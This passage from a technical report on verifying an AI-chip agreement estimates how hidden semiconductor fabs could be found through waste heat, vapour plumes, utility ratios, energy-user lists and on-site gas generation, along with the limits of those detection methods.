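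The program uses the image to estimate the temperature of the water entering the tower. It starts with an assumed value, calculates how warm the air leaving the tower should be in that day's weather, and adjusts the value until the result matches the temperature in the image. The analyst must supply the air temperature and humidity and know or estimate the flow of cooling water. The program also traces the camera's line of sight, because a satellite looking at an angle sees part of the fan opening, part of the deck around it and part of the ring that encloses the fan.

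Even the starting temperature in this calculation needs correction. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, give a table for converting a tower's apparent temperature in a thermal image into its real temperature. Their corrections range from about 1 to 9 °C, as large as most of the differences calculated above. In the medium fab's cells, a 1 °C error in the outgoing air temperature would change the estimated heat by about 8% on the cold day and 14% on the humid one.

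Not knowing the fan speed causes a larger error. A cell 14 °C warmer than the air could be removing 7 MW with its fan at full speed or 3.5 MW at half speed. Aleman and Garrett report that towers at suspected weapons sites often run for long periods with the fans off and warm water still circulating, and seem to release little heat for their size. Researchers measured working towers on and around the Savannah River Site in 2004 and 2005 to improve the model for such cases. A fab with spare cells, or one that is still starting up, would present the same difficulty. An analyst might estimate a fab's heat output to within a factor of two from one good image, and more closely with several images and a reliable estimate of the airflow.

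### Vapour plumes in cold weather

In winter, a tower's plume may be easier to detect than its fan openings. Air at 18 °C holds much more water than air at 4 °C, so when the two mix, the mixture can contain more vapour than it can hold. The excess condenses into droplets. As more outside air mixes in, the plume dries out and the droplets evaporate. Zhang and von Hippel calculate the dilution at which the plume disappears:

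dilution = (T_out − T_air) ÷ (T_c − T_air)

T_c is the temperature at which the mixture is just saturated. For the medium fab on the cold day, T_c is about 9 °C, so the plume disappears once its excess vapour is nearly three times as dilute. At 95% humidity instead of 80%, the excess vapour must become about eleven times as dilute before the plume disappears. In the mild, hot and desert cases, the mixture becomes unsaturated nearly at once, so there is almost no plume.

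With typical values for how fast smoke spreads in the wind, the formula gives each of the fab's cells a visible plume about 25 m long on the cold day, or 70 m in very still air. At 95% humidity, the lengths are roughly 90 m and 240 m. These figures are rough because the fans stir the air as they expel it and neighbouring plumes merge. A row of six 25 m plumes is easy to see in a daylight image with 1 m pixels. Even the barely visible vapour at Pakistan's Khushab reactor has shown up in images.

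Plumes also increase the thermal signal. If the six plumes together cover 1,500 m² and average 7 °C warmer than the ground, they would raise the temperature of a 100 m pixel by about 1 °C, four times as much as the fan openings. Landsat could then detect the medium fab on a cold, damp day. But the plumes might be thin enough for the cold ground to show through, and the weather that makes long plumes often brings clouds.

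White vapour is hard to see over snow in visible light. In daylight images taken in the shortwave infrared, at wavelengths of 1.55 to 1.75 µm or 2.10 to 2.35 µm, vapour plumes look white and snow looks dark, according to Zhang and von Hippel. Sentinel-2 has bands in both ranges, with 20 m pixels, so its images might show the merged plumes of a large fab, but probably not the single short plume of a small one.

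### Rivers, ponds and sewers

An operator can avoid warm cooling towers by putting the heat into water, but a cooling pond is the worst choice for hiding it. At Zhang and von Hippel's estimate of 3.7 km² per gigawatt, the medium fab would need a pond of about 18 hectares. The pond would cover about 18 Landsat thermal pixels and be 5 to 15 °C warmer than it would be without the plant.

A river or bay hides the heat better because the warm patch is small. At the Savannah River Site, an aircraft photographed the streams of hot water from two reactors, each running at more than 2.5 GW. The streams were about 4 km long and covered more than 0.5 km² with water at least 5 °C warmer than the river. Scaled down in proportion, a 50 MW discharge would warm about half a hectare, or half of one Landsat pixel, even if the operator did nothing to dilute it.

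A plant's outfall may be visible in satellite images even if its heat can't be detected. India's Cirus and Dhruva reactors near Mumbai, with a combined power of 140 MW, discharge their cooling water into a bay. A satellite image from February 2000, with 1 m pixels, shows the discharge as a lighter stream mixing into darker water. Such a stream would show that a plant pumps a lot of water, and an analyst could estimate the flow from the size of the intake.

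A sewer can carry away only a little of a fab's heat. By NIST's figures, TSMC's first Phoenix fab will discharge about 14,400 m³ of water a day. If that water is 10 °C warmer than when it came in, it carries 7 MW, about 5% of the heat the fab releases. To get rid of all 50 MW this way, the medium fab would have to discharge about 100,000 m³ a day, more than twice what a treatment plant for a town of 100,000 people might handle.

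### Heating a town

The most useful way to disguise waste heat is to sell it for heating homes, because it then escapes through thousands of ordinary roofs and windows. Many cities in northern Europe, Russia and China pipe hot water from central plants to homes, and a fab could feed such a network if heat pumps raised the temperature of its cooling-tower water from 35 °C to 70 °C or more. If the pumps delivered 3.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, the medium fab would need another 17 MW of power and would supply about 59 MW of heat, enough for roughly 24,000 homes at a winter average of 2.5 kW each.

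The Soviet weapons programme set a precedent for heating towns with waste heat. When Zhang and von Hippel wrote in 2000, three Russian plutonium reactors were still running because they heated nearby towns. The two that supplied Seversk and Tomsk also had large cooling towers. A heating network has little use for heat in July, so a fab that runs all year would still need towers or another outlet in summer, when wet towers are hardest to see in thermal images. The searcher's best clue would probably be in the network's records, which would show the old boiler plant burning less fuel than expected for the number of homes on the network.

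### Putting the heat underground

A plant can also pump up groundwater, use it for cooling and return the warmed water to the ground some distance away. In *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor*, Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues (2016) examined whether a secret reactor could cool itself this way while releasing 10 to 30 MW, which is between the heat loads of the small and medium fabs. They concluded that it looks feasible in suitable ground, though they knew of no confirmed case.

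The main risk is that the warm water flows back to the extraction well. To prevent this indefinitely, natural groundwater flow has to carry the heat away, and the two wells must be at least this far apart:

L = 2V ÷ (π × b × K × I)

V is the pumping rate, b is the thickness of the aquifer, K is how easily water passes through it, and I is the slope of the water table or pressure that drives the flow. In an aquifer that Kim and colleagues consider typical, a 30 MW reactor that heats the water by 70 °C would need 8,900 m³ a day and a gap of 6.5 km. One large well could supply that much water.

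This is harder for a fab because its waste heat is much cooler. The chillers can hardly return groundwater at 90 °C, as the hypothetical reactor would. If they warm it from 20 to 40 °C, each megawatt of heat needs three and a half times as much water. The operator might accept a shorter gap and let the warm water come back eventually. The last column of the table gives the gap that would delay its return for about four years in an aquifer 50 m thick with still groundwater. For simplicity, it treats all the wells on each side as one.

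| Reference fab | Water pumped, m³ a day | Extraction wells | Gap to avoid return indefinitely | Gap for four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 5,200 | 1 | 3.8 km | 0.5 km |
| Medium, 50 MW | 52,000 | 6 | 38 km | 1.6 km |
| Large, 200 MW | 206,000 | 24 | 150 km | 3.2 km |

The small fab could therefore run for several years on two wells half a kilometre apart. The medium fab would need a well field like those that supply cities, a similar number of wells to return the water, and pipes at least a metre wide between them. The large fab is implausible except over an unusually fast-flowing aquifer.

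Thermal satellites would probably miss the heat. Kim and colleagues estimate that a few metres of limestone over the warm water would keep the surface warming below the satellites' detection limit, and that insulation could hide the pipes. The small fab would warm a disc of rock about 300 m across in its first year and 900 m across after ten years, but that rock would be tens of metres underground. If it leaked, fab water at 40 °C would also be less conspicuous than reactor water at 90 °C.

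Other evidence would remain. Drilling rigs are visible, and crews must return to clean the injection wells, which clog with fine particles, minerals and bacteria. Pumping can also move the ground. In dry places, radar satellites can measure this movement to about 1 mm, and they have detected it at geothermal plants. Temperature loggers in springs and monitoring wells could record water that is too warm for the season, although Kim and colleagues calculate that groundwater in one suitable limestone aquifer would travel only about 0.7 km a year.

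Kim and colleagues worry about wells failing because a reactor that loses its cooling can melt. A fab that lost its wells would stop production and ruin some wafers, so its operator could accept less reliable wells, with fewer spares and no emergency cooling pond. This would leave less for a satellite to photograph.

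## Could these loads be told apart from a data centre's or another factory's?

An analyst who has found an unexplained 50 MW load still has to work out what kind of plant is drawing it. The site's utilities know how much electricity, gas and water it takes, how much wastewater it returns and, if someone samples the sewer, what the wastewater contains. Any one of these figures fits many kinds of plant, but the ratios between them are more useful because they depend more on what a plant does than on its size.

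### Ratios for seven kinds of plant

The most complete figures for a fab come from Clay, where Micron plans four. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects them to use 15,674 GWh of electricity a year and up to 9.7 billion cubic feet of natural gas, enough to release about 2,950 GWh of heat. For each MWh of electricity, the site would take in 4.2 m³ of fresh water and burn up to 0.19 MWh of gas. According to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*, the department approved federal money for the project on 16 December 2025. The energy and water figures are still forecasts because the fabs aren't running yet.

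The second row of the table uses NIST's planning figures for TSMC's three Phoenix fabs and assumes that their recycling plant reaches its 95% target. The range of data-centre loads is based on the Federation of American Scientists' figures. The data centre's water use is calculated in the same way as the medium reference fab's cooling water, assuming that 80 to 100% of the heat leaves as vapour. The other rows and all the load factors are rough engineering estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of two.

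| Plant | Average load | Load factor | Water taken in, m³ per MWh | Share of water discharged | Gas burned, as a share of electricity | Typical wastewater contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab (Clay plan) | 450 MW each | 90–95% | 4.2 | 75% | 19% | Fluoride, ammonia, TMAH, copper |
| Fab recycling 95% of its wastewater (Phoenix plan) | 119 MW each | 90–95% | 1.8 | 17% | 15% | The same, after treatment |
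| Data centre with cooling towers | Tens to hundreds of MW | 70–90% | 1.5–1.8 | 20% | Almost none | Concentrated salts, biocides |
| Display-panel plant | 50–300 MW | 90–95% | 4–10 | 70–85% | 5–20% | Fluoride, TMAH, phosphate, metals |
| Battery-cell plant | 30–150 MW | 80–90% | 0.5–2 | 20–50% | 30–100% | Solvent, lithium, nickel |
| Polysilicon plant | 200–800 MW | 95% or more | 1–3 | 20–50% | 10–30% | Chlorides, silica |
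| Aluminium smelter | 200–900 MW | 97–99% | 0.1–0.7 | Varies widely | 5–10% | Fluoride, aluminium, oil |
| Pharmaceutical plant | 2–20 MW | 60–80% | 5–20 | 70–90% | 100–200% | Organic matter, solvents, cleaning agents |

Aluminium smelters are the easiest to rule out. A 400 MW smelter might take in 1,000 to 7,000 m³ of water a day, while a fab with the same load and Clay's ratio would take in about 40,000. But smelters also discharge fluoride, from the molten salt in their pots, so a chemist who found only fluoride in a river could mistake a smelter for a fab.

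Pharmaceutical plants, like fabs, use a lot of water relative to their electricity use, but they also burn gas to make steam, using at least as much energy from gas as from electricity. Battery plants need heat to dry their electrodes and take in little water. Both kinds of plant also have less steady loads than a fab.

### Telling a fab from a data centre

Water discharged per MWh is the ratio that best separates a fab from a data centre. The Clay fabs would discharge about 3.2 m³. A data centre with cooling towers discharges about 0.3 m³, because it has no wafers to rinse and drains only enough water to stop salts building up.

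The difference disappears if the fab recycles its wastewater. If they met their 95% recycling target, the Phoenix fabs would also discharge about 0.3 m³ per MWh and take in about 1.8 m³, so their water use would look like a data centre's. A violator would need little electricity for recycling and would have an innocent reason to do it in any dry region.

Gas use would still differ, since a data centre on grid power burns almost none. But a fab operator can replace gas boilers with heat pumps and use electric burners to destroy waste gases. The Commerce Department expects Micron's gas use to fall as substitutes become available. A fab that recycles its water and uses no gas would resemble a data centre on every utility meter, although an AI data centre's load can swing by megawatts within seconds when thousands of chips start and stop together.

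Two other clues are harder to remove, and one is nitrogen. A data centre has no use for a steady supply of nitrogen, so an air-separation plant next to a supposed data centre would be suspicious. The Commerce Department expects nitrogen and other gas systems to take 24% of Clay's electricity, compared with 41% for production tools, 31% for air handling and water treatment, and 4% for offices and everything else. If a gas company owns the air-separation plant, though, its load may be on a separate bill. The fab's own meter would then show about a quarter less electricity, and every ratio in the table would rise by about a third.

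The other clue is hazardous waste. Clay would produce about 50,300 US tons a year at full size, or 2.9 kg per MWh. At that rate the small fab would produce about 130 tonnes a year, ten times the amount at which American rules class a site as a large generator. Data centres produce hardly any apart from old batteries. Where haulers have to report each shipment, their records could distinguish a recycling fab from a data centre, but many chemical and pharmaceutical plants would produce the same waste.

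### The cleanroom industries

Display-panel plants are the hardest to distinguish from fabs. They print circuits on sheets of glass in cleanrooms, using much the same steps as a fab, so they run day and night, use nitrogen and rinse with very pure water. Their discharge contains fluoride and TMAH. In the table, their ranges for water, gas and load factor all include or overlap the values for Clay.

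Solar-cell factories etch silicon with hydrofluoric acid, and makers of LEDs, sensors and power electronics use many of the same tools as fabs. Some LED, sensor and power-electronics plants are fabs in every technical sense, but make chips that no AI agreement would restrict. Utility evidence cannot show which kind of chip a plant makes.

Official industry labels don't help much. A Chinese government list of exemplary electricity users, *Typical Cases of Electricity Demand-Side Management in Chinese Industry*, puts a LONGi plant in Yinchuan under "semiconductor". LONGi makes solar panels, and the entry describes improvements to furnaces that grow silicon crystals. An inspector searching for chip factories by that label would visit a crystal factory, and a violator could use any label, including this one, as cover.

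The size of a load can narrow the possibilities. Few display or polysilicon plants draw as little as 5 MW, because both industries need large plants to be competitive. But a 5 MW load could easily belong to a pharmaceutical plant, a hospital, a cold store or a small data centre, and there are far more of these.

### How many sites would an analyst have to sort?

Nobody publishes a count of large loads by size. The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory explains in *Sources of Industrial Energy Data for the United States* that most of the country's industrial energy data covers whole industries, not individual plants. The Federation of American Scientists found no complete public database of data centres either. The counts therefore have to be estimated.

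Suppose that industrial sites and data centres between 1 and 1,000 MW draw 80 GW in total, a plausible figure for the United States, where industry averages about 114 GW. Suppose also that each doubling of site size accounts for the same total load, so that sites of 2 to 4 MW together draw as much as sites of 200 to 400 MW. There are about ten doublings from 1 to 1,000 MW, with 8 GW in each. Sites between 2.5 and 10 MW span two doublings, so they would draw 16 GW. At an average of 4.6 MW each, there would be about 3,500 of them.

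The table repeats this count for the other two reference fabs, including every site whose load is between half and twice the fab's. It also gives the expected results of testing those sites with a method that flags 95% of fabs and 5% of other plants, assuming one site in each group is an undeclared fab.

| Fab sought | Similar-sized sites | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the fab | After a second, independent test |
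|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 3,500 | 174 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Medium, 50 MW | 350 | 17 | 5% | 51% |
| Large, 200 MW | 87 | 4 | 18% | 81% |

Even if the site counts are off by a factor of two or three, a flagged site would still be much more likely to be the fab if the fab is large than if it is small. China uses several times as much industrial electricity as the United States, so its counts would be higher. The number of data centres is also growing. The Federation of American Scientists cites a forecast that data centres will use 9 to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% now.

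### Why a good test still produces false alarms

On the same assumptions, the country would have roughly 1,000 sites above 10 MW. If one of them is a hidden fab, the test wrongly flags about 50 others, and a flagged site has about a 2% chance of being the fab, as in the earlier example. Raising the detection rate from the 90% used there to 95% barely changes that chance, because nearly all the flagged sites are false positives.

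Odds make the effect of further tests easier to follow:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of fabs flagged ÷ share of other plants flagged)

The fraction in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The odds start at 1 to 999 and become 19 to 999 after one positive test, which is the 2%. A second positive test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 999, or about 27%. A third would raise the chance to 87%.

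This multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that a non-fab that passes one test is no more likely than other non-fabs to pass the next. Utility tests are seldom independent. Water intake per MWh and the share of water discharged come from the same meters, and recycling changes both. A display plant that resembles a fab in its water use will probably also resemble one in its load factor, gas use and chemistry, because these similarities have the same cause.

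Suppose that 20 of the 50 innocent sites flagged by the first test are cleanroom plants that the second test always flags too. The second test clears all but one or two of the other 30, so about 21 innocent sites remain flagged. The chance that a site flagged by both tests is the fab then rises only to 4%, not 27%.

Deception makes the tests even less independent. An operator who recycles the water, replaces the gas boilers and bribes one utility clerk may defeat all the tests at once. If the state supplies all the records, a single decision to falsify them has the same effect.

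The best second test therefore uses a different kind of evidence from a different source, such as satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists notes that data centres usually have rows of backup generators along their walls, while a building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. A fab would have fewer generators than a data centre, because it usually backs up only its safety systems and most sensitive tools, but it would have exhaust stacks and tanks of liquid gas. Purchases of photoresist or spare parts for lithography machines would be even better evidence, since few plants outside the cleanroom industries need them.

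The 95% and 5% are also only illustrative. To measure the real rates, researchers would need meter data from dozens of fabs and hundreds of other plants, including fabs whose operators were trying to disguise them.

### Cues for inspection

A 2% chance is far too low to support an accusation, but it may be enough to justify a visit. An inspector walking through a building can tell a pharmaceutical plant from a fab within an hour, and 51 visits are not many. Routine energy inspections already happen on a larger scale. Yunnan's Department of Industry and Information Technology (2019) planned site visits to 149 energy-intensive companies in that Chinese province, including 61 phosphorus chemical plants, 25 ferroalloy plants and a polysilicon plant. It also planned to check the records of 176 steel, cement and aluminium plants and visit 50 of them chosen at random. That is about 200 visits in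 a year, though a government can inspect its own companies much more easily than foreign inspectors can.

Baker and colleagues would similarly use satellite images, including infrared ones, and public information to choose suspect sites for inspection. A determined violator could evade these methods, but Baker and colleagues point out that doing so takes contractors and accomplices who could talk, which may expose the violator to stronger checks. The same applies to a fab disguised as a data centre, which would need water-treatment engineers, false records and an explanation for why no servers arrive.

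An agreement could also set a quota of random visits, so that an inspection would not imply suspicion. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2021) reported on-site checks of at least 10% of the city's key industrial and telecom energy users. If 10% of sites were selected at random each year, a fab posing as another kind of plant would have a 59% chance of escaping selection for five years. At the 30% that Yunnan used for its records check, the chance would be 17%. Inspectors could then use utility ratios to choose additional sites to visit.

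Publishing the details of verification methods lets outsiders test them but helps violators design around them, so Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some details and keeping others secret. For utility evidence, an agreement could publish which meters inspectors read but not the thresholds that trigger a visit. An operator who knew that visits began above 1 m³ of wastewater per MWh would recycle enough water to stay below that level.

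### A declared list of large loads

A list of known loads improves the odds as much as another good test. Suppose the state declares the purposes of 950 of the 1,000 sites, and inspectors confirm them by visits or independent records. If the fab is among the 50 unexplained sites, a single test flags two or three other sites and probably the fab, so a flagged site has a 28% chance of being the fab. The list would still help if the fab could imitate a data centre's meter readings, which would defeat a second utility test. But inspectors would have to catch false entries, so they would still need to visit some declared sites.

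Several governments already keep lists of this kind, and China's energy-saving rules are the broadest precedent. The Chinese government's draft *Measures for Energy Conservation Management of Key Energy-Using Units* (2016), published for comment, defines key energy users as organisations that use at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, and lets officials add those that use 5,000 to 10,000. National and provincial authorities would regularly publish the names. Counting electricity at its energy content, 10,000 tonnes a year equals an average load of 9.3 MW. The small reference fab uses the equivalent of about 5,400 tonnes a year, just enough for officials to add it, while the medium one would be well over the main threshold.

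The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *2024 List of Key Energy Users* shows a weakness of this approach. The city's largest users include a cloud-computing company, a major hospital, and the local companies that run McDonald's, KFC and Pizza Hut. The draft rules count energy by legal entity, so a chain of small restaurants can qualify even though no single restaurant comes close to the threshold. A violator could exploit the same rule by dividing a fab's bills among several companies, each below it. An agreement should count energy by connection point instead.

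Chinese lists also vary in what they include. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2021) set an energy cap in tonnes of coal equivalent for each company it named. The Shanghai Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *List of Units under Carbon Allowance Management for 2026* gives each company's district, but labels a steelmaker, a BASF chemical plant and an aluminium-foil factory all as "industry".

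Germany has a list that is closer to what a fab search needs. Large users there pay lower grid fees if one connection point uses more than 10 GWh a year and runs for at least 7,000 full-load hours (annual consumption divided by peak load). These thresholds correspond to a load factor of 80% and an average load of about 1.1 MW, so all three reference fabs would qualify and most towns and single-shift factories would not. Users must notify the federal regulator, and grid operators publish the notifications. BS Netz (2025), the grid operator in Braunschweig, gives the meter identifier, case number and period of validity for each.

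An inspector could use such a list to find steady loads, but it contains only users who want the discount, and a hidden fab would pay the full price. The published entry also shows a meter number instead of a name, so an inspector would need the operator's help to locate the site. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that power-intensive users are usually in chemicals, paper, metals, steel, glass or plastics, a list that doesn't include fabs. It adds that more and more data centres with very high consumption have connected in recent years.

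Water and gas records could shorten the list further. The county water authority that would supply Clay has about 105,000 customer accounts, of which only 48 are industrial, according to the Commerce Department. National Grid has 425 industrial or other large gas customers on special contracts across upstate New York. An inspector who compared the electricity list with these records would soon find a site that uses as much power and water as a fab but is declared as a warehouse.

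### Would states agree to it?

Many states would object that such a list gives away too much. An enemy could use it to choose bombing targets or estimate the output of weapons plants, as the CIA did with Soviet electricity. Companies would worry about competitors, since a rise in electricity use can reveal new production lines. For this reason, the American government's EIA (2025) replaces numbers in its manufacturing energy survey with a "D" where they would reveal data about individual establishments.

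The existing lists show that governments will publish some of this information, and that companies will hand over data in return for cheaper power. *Merkblatt Industriestrompreis* (2026), a leaflet from Germany's energy-aid agency, BAFA, describes a new subsidy for 2026 to 2028 to companies that use a lot of electricity and compete internationally. But each state decides what goes into its lists and can leave out a military plant without breaking a promise.

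A third-party inspectorate could hold the list, so an agreement wouldn't need to make it public. Baker and colleagues think states may trust such a body more than a rival government, though it would lack a major power's intelligence services. They also describe tests that give inspectors only a yes or no. For this list, software could compare each site's electricity, water and gas use with its declared purpose and report only the sites that don't fit.

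Shanghai's energy rules already cover fairly small sites. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) planned to check the energy use of data centres with 800 or more standard racks, or about 2 MW at the usual 2.5 kW per rack. An agreement aimed only at medium and large fabs could start at 20 MW and require a few hundred entries instead of several thousand, but it would miss the small fab.

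A state could still refuse to list its military sites, which are an obvious place to hide a fab. Inspectors might accept a count of those sites and the total load supplied to each, with a short visit to confirm that a building contains no lithography machines. Baker and colleagues note that a verification regime may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors can. That would put pressure on a state that had agreed to list its sites and then blocked a visit, but not on one that had never agreed to declare them.

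## How far can on-site generation hide a fab's power use?

A fab that generates all its own electricity would not appear on any list of large grid customers. It would have no utility meter for inspectors to read and no high-voltage line for satellites to photograph. It would still need transformers and switchgear, but they would be smaller than a grid substation and could go indoors.

But the operator then has to run a power plant, which needs fuel unless it is solar. Generators lose more than half of the fuel's energy as heat.

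### A 50 MW fab on natural gas

A mid-sized gas turbine or a large gas engine turns about 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity. To supply the medium reference fab, the generators would burn 125 MW of gas. Each cubic metre contains about 36 MJ, so:

gas per day = 125 MW × 86,400 s ÷ 36 MJ/m³ = 300,000 m³

Burning gas emits 117 pounds of CO2 per million BTU, according to Trinity Consultants' *PSD/NNSR Air Permit Application 2 for the Proposed Air Permit Project* (2025), part of Micron's filing for its first two fabs at Clay. At that rate, the generators would emit about 0.2 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

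The site would also release 2.5 times as much heat as the fab alone, because the generators would lose 75 MW in addition to the 50 MW that becomes heat in the fab. In a simple turbine, nearly all of the 75 MW goes up the stack in exhaust at about 540 °C. The exhaust needs roughly 15 m² of openings, or three stacks 2.5 m wide. Seen from directly above, stack walls at 500 °C would make a 100 m Landsat pixel appear about 2 °C warmer, ten times the effect of the fab's cooling towers on a cold day. In a mid-wave infrared image with 3.5 m pixels, a stack would be about a thousand times brighter than the ground.

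The operator can cool the exhaust by sending it through a boiler, then use the steam to heat and humidify the fab's cleanroom air or to run chillers that use heat instead of electricity. The exhaust then leaves at perhaps 120 °C, and Landsat would probably miss it, but the sharper camera would still detect the stacks easily.

A gas supply is not suspicious in itself, because fabs on the grid also burn gas. The utility plans a gas main 3.1 miles long and 16 inches wide for Micron's site. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects each fab there to use 174,528 thousand cubic feet a month, or about 163,000 m³ a day. Scaling that figure down by electrical load gives 18,000 m³ a day for the medium fab if it bought its electricity. Generating its own would raise its gas use about seventeenfold.

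At 40 bar, a gas pipe about 11 cm wide could carry 300,000 m³ a day, and there is little to see once the trench is filled in. The gas company's records are a better place to look. An inspector who compared them with the electricity records would find a site that buys as much gas as a power station but almost no electricity. National Grid has 425 large gas users in upstate New York, which suggests that the list to check would be fairly short. An operator could avoid the pipeline by trucking in liquefied gas, about twelve tankers a day, or by building the fab on a gas field.

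### Spare generators

Leaving the grid protects a fab from voltage dips caused by faults on long overhead lines, but makes every generator failure far more serious. Losing 10 MW has little effect on a large grid, but a private plant with five 10 MW generators would lose a fifth of its supply at once if one failed.

The next table shows how many spare generators the medium fab might need to cover breakdowns alone. It assumes that each 10 MW generator is broken down 5% of the time and that failures are independent.

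| Generators installed | Total capacity | Hours a year with less than 50 MW available |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 MW | 1,980 |
| 6 | 60 MW | 290 |
| 7 | 70 MW | 33 |
| 8 | 80 MW | 3 |
| 9 | 90 MW | 0.3 |

A builder would want eight or nine, because a single bad interruption can wipe out weeks of output. Servicing would take further generators out of action, so the real numbers would be somewhat worse. A blocked fuel line could also stop every generator at once, and spares don't protect against that.

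Standby generators also take minutes to start, and batteries are the obvious way to fill the gap. xAI has 150 MW of them at its Memphis data centre to help it ride through outages, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The medium fab could cover the loss of one generator for ten minutes with 10 MW of batteries holding 1.7 MWh, which would fit in a few shipping containers.

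Fabs on the grid have generators too. Trinity Consultants list 118 emergency diesel generators for Micron's first two fabs, each limited to 100 hours a year, and six gas boilers, each limited to 6,000 hours. If each generator delivers 2.5 MW, a common size, each fab has about 150 MW of backup. That is a third of its worst-case load and not enough for normal production.

*Micron New York Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a permit summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency, also lists boilers and emergency generators. The stacks it describes are up to 52 m high and 7.3 m wide, far larger than the medium fab's turbines would need. An analyst therefore can't conclude from generators, fuel tanks and tall stacks that a fab is off the grid.

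How often the generators run is much better evidence. A backup generator that runs 100 hours a year is on about 1% of the time. A single image of a hot generator might show a routine test, but the chance that the generator is running in two images taken on randomly chosen nights is less than 1 in 7,000. A row of generators that is hot in every image is almost certainly supplying the site.

### SK hynix's power stations

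Some large chipmakers already generate their own power. SK hynix, a South Korean memory-chip company, owns a 585 MW gas-fired plant at Cheongju that started up in 2024, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Smart Energy Center (Cheongju) power station*. Global Energy Monitor's *Smart Energy Center (Icheon) power station* lists a similar plant at Icheon with a capacity of at least 570 MW. Both plants also supply heat, and Asia Business Daily reports that SK hynix's fabs at the two sites get their heat and steam from the company's own power plants or boilers.

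Each plant could supply the large reference fab nearly three times over, so the engineering is manageable. But the fabs are also connected to the national grid, so they don't prove that a fab can run for years using only on-site power. Power stations of this size attract attention even where nobody cares what they power. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects worldwide, publishes both plants' approximate coordinates, capacity and fuel, based partly on Korean newspaper reports.

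A third example is the gas plant that the South Korean government has approved inside the planned chip cluster at Yongin, as Sharma reports in *South Korea approves 1.05GW gas power plant for Yongin Semiconductor Cluster*. Asia Business Daily notes that generating power close to its users reduces the cost of large transmission lines. A violator would want to avoid those lines for a different reason, because their rows of towers are visible.

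### Turbines at Memphis and Southaven

xAI's data centres near Memphis are the best test of whether outsiders can detect private generation. xAI used gas turbines to start the first, Colossus 1, before its grid connection was ready.

According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, residents were the first to notice the turbines. The Center, which opposes the project, asked the county for the site's permits in August 2024 and learned that there were none. In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines. Photographs from an aircraft on 9 April showed 35, and the mayor of Memphis then claimed that only 15 were running. On 24 April the Center sent up a photographer with a thermal camera, whose images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

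The campaigners could count the turbines in ordinary photographs, but they needed thermal images to tell how many were running. Inspectors looking at a suspected fab would face the same problem. The campaigners had the advantage over inspectors of already knowing the address and being able to fly over it legally.

xAI hid its next power plant a little better, though probably not on purpose. An affiliate bought the site of a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Fences and trees blocked the view from the street, and the first public sign that turbines were running was complaints about noise in November 2025. Gillies, in *Inside the reporting*, interviews Evan Simon, a journalist who flew a thermal drone from a neighbour's garden. As soon as it cleared the treetops, he could see hot stacks that looked like "giant burning candles". Experts who studied his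 images agreed that at least 15 turbines were running, and emails between xAI's consultants and the state regulators confirmed that 27 were on the site.

Those turbines were still on their lorry trailers, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. Together they could produce nearly 500 MW, or about 18 MW each. Three would power the medium fab, and five would keep it running with one broken and another being serviced. A violator could therefore buy a suitable mobile power plant without years of construction.

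In a closed country, searchers could not request regulators' emails or launch a flight nearby, so they would depend on satellites. SatVu's *Economic monitoring* includes a HotSat-1 image of the Yokohama power station in Japan, and SatVu says the image shows which turbines are on. This is easier to believe than its claim about the bitcoin-mine image, because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air around a chiller.

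A private gas plant beside a large windowless building is also becoming less unusual. Huang (2026), in *AI data-center expansion shifts focus to time-to-power*, reports that companies are considering on-site generation because grids can't keep up with the growth of data centres. A fab could hide among these sites, but under an agreement that limits AI computing, being mistaken for an undeclared data centre would be about as bad as being identified as a fab.

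### Can satellites see the exhaust?

Gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), some of which turn into nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which satellites can measure. According to a passage on programmer Simon Willison's blog, catalytic controls, which the Memphis turbines lacked, cut NOx in the exhaust from 9 to 2 parts per million. The table applies these two levels to the reference fabs.

The last two columns estimate how much the generators would add to one satellite reading, assuming a wind of 4 m/s. The NO2 estimate also assumes that the plume spreads across a pixel 5 km wide, that three quarters of the NOx has become NO2, and that the exhaust is at the higher level. The CO2 estimate assumes a pixel 2 km wide.

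| Reference fab | Gas, m³ a day | CO2, tonnes a year | NOx, tonnes a year | NO2 added, µmol/m² | CO2 added, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 30,000 | 20,000 | 1 to 6 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Medium, 50 MW | 300,000 | 200,000 | 12 to 56 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Large, 200 MW | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 50 to 220 | 6 | 0.2 |

The main instrument for NO2 is TROPOMI, on Europe's Sentinel-5P satellite, which covers nearly the whole world every day in pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 km. One reading has a random error of roughly 10 µmol/m², which is larger than anything in the table. Averaging 100 clear days reduces the error to about 1 µmol/m². The large fab should then stand out over empty land if its turbines have no catalysts, while the medium fab would be only slightly above the noise. With catalysts, the large fab's signal would be about as weak as the medium fab's without catalysts,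 and the medium fab would be undetectable. Over a big city, where traffic often adds 100 µmol/m² or more, even the large fab would be hard to find.

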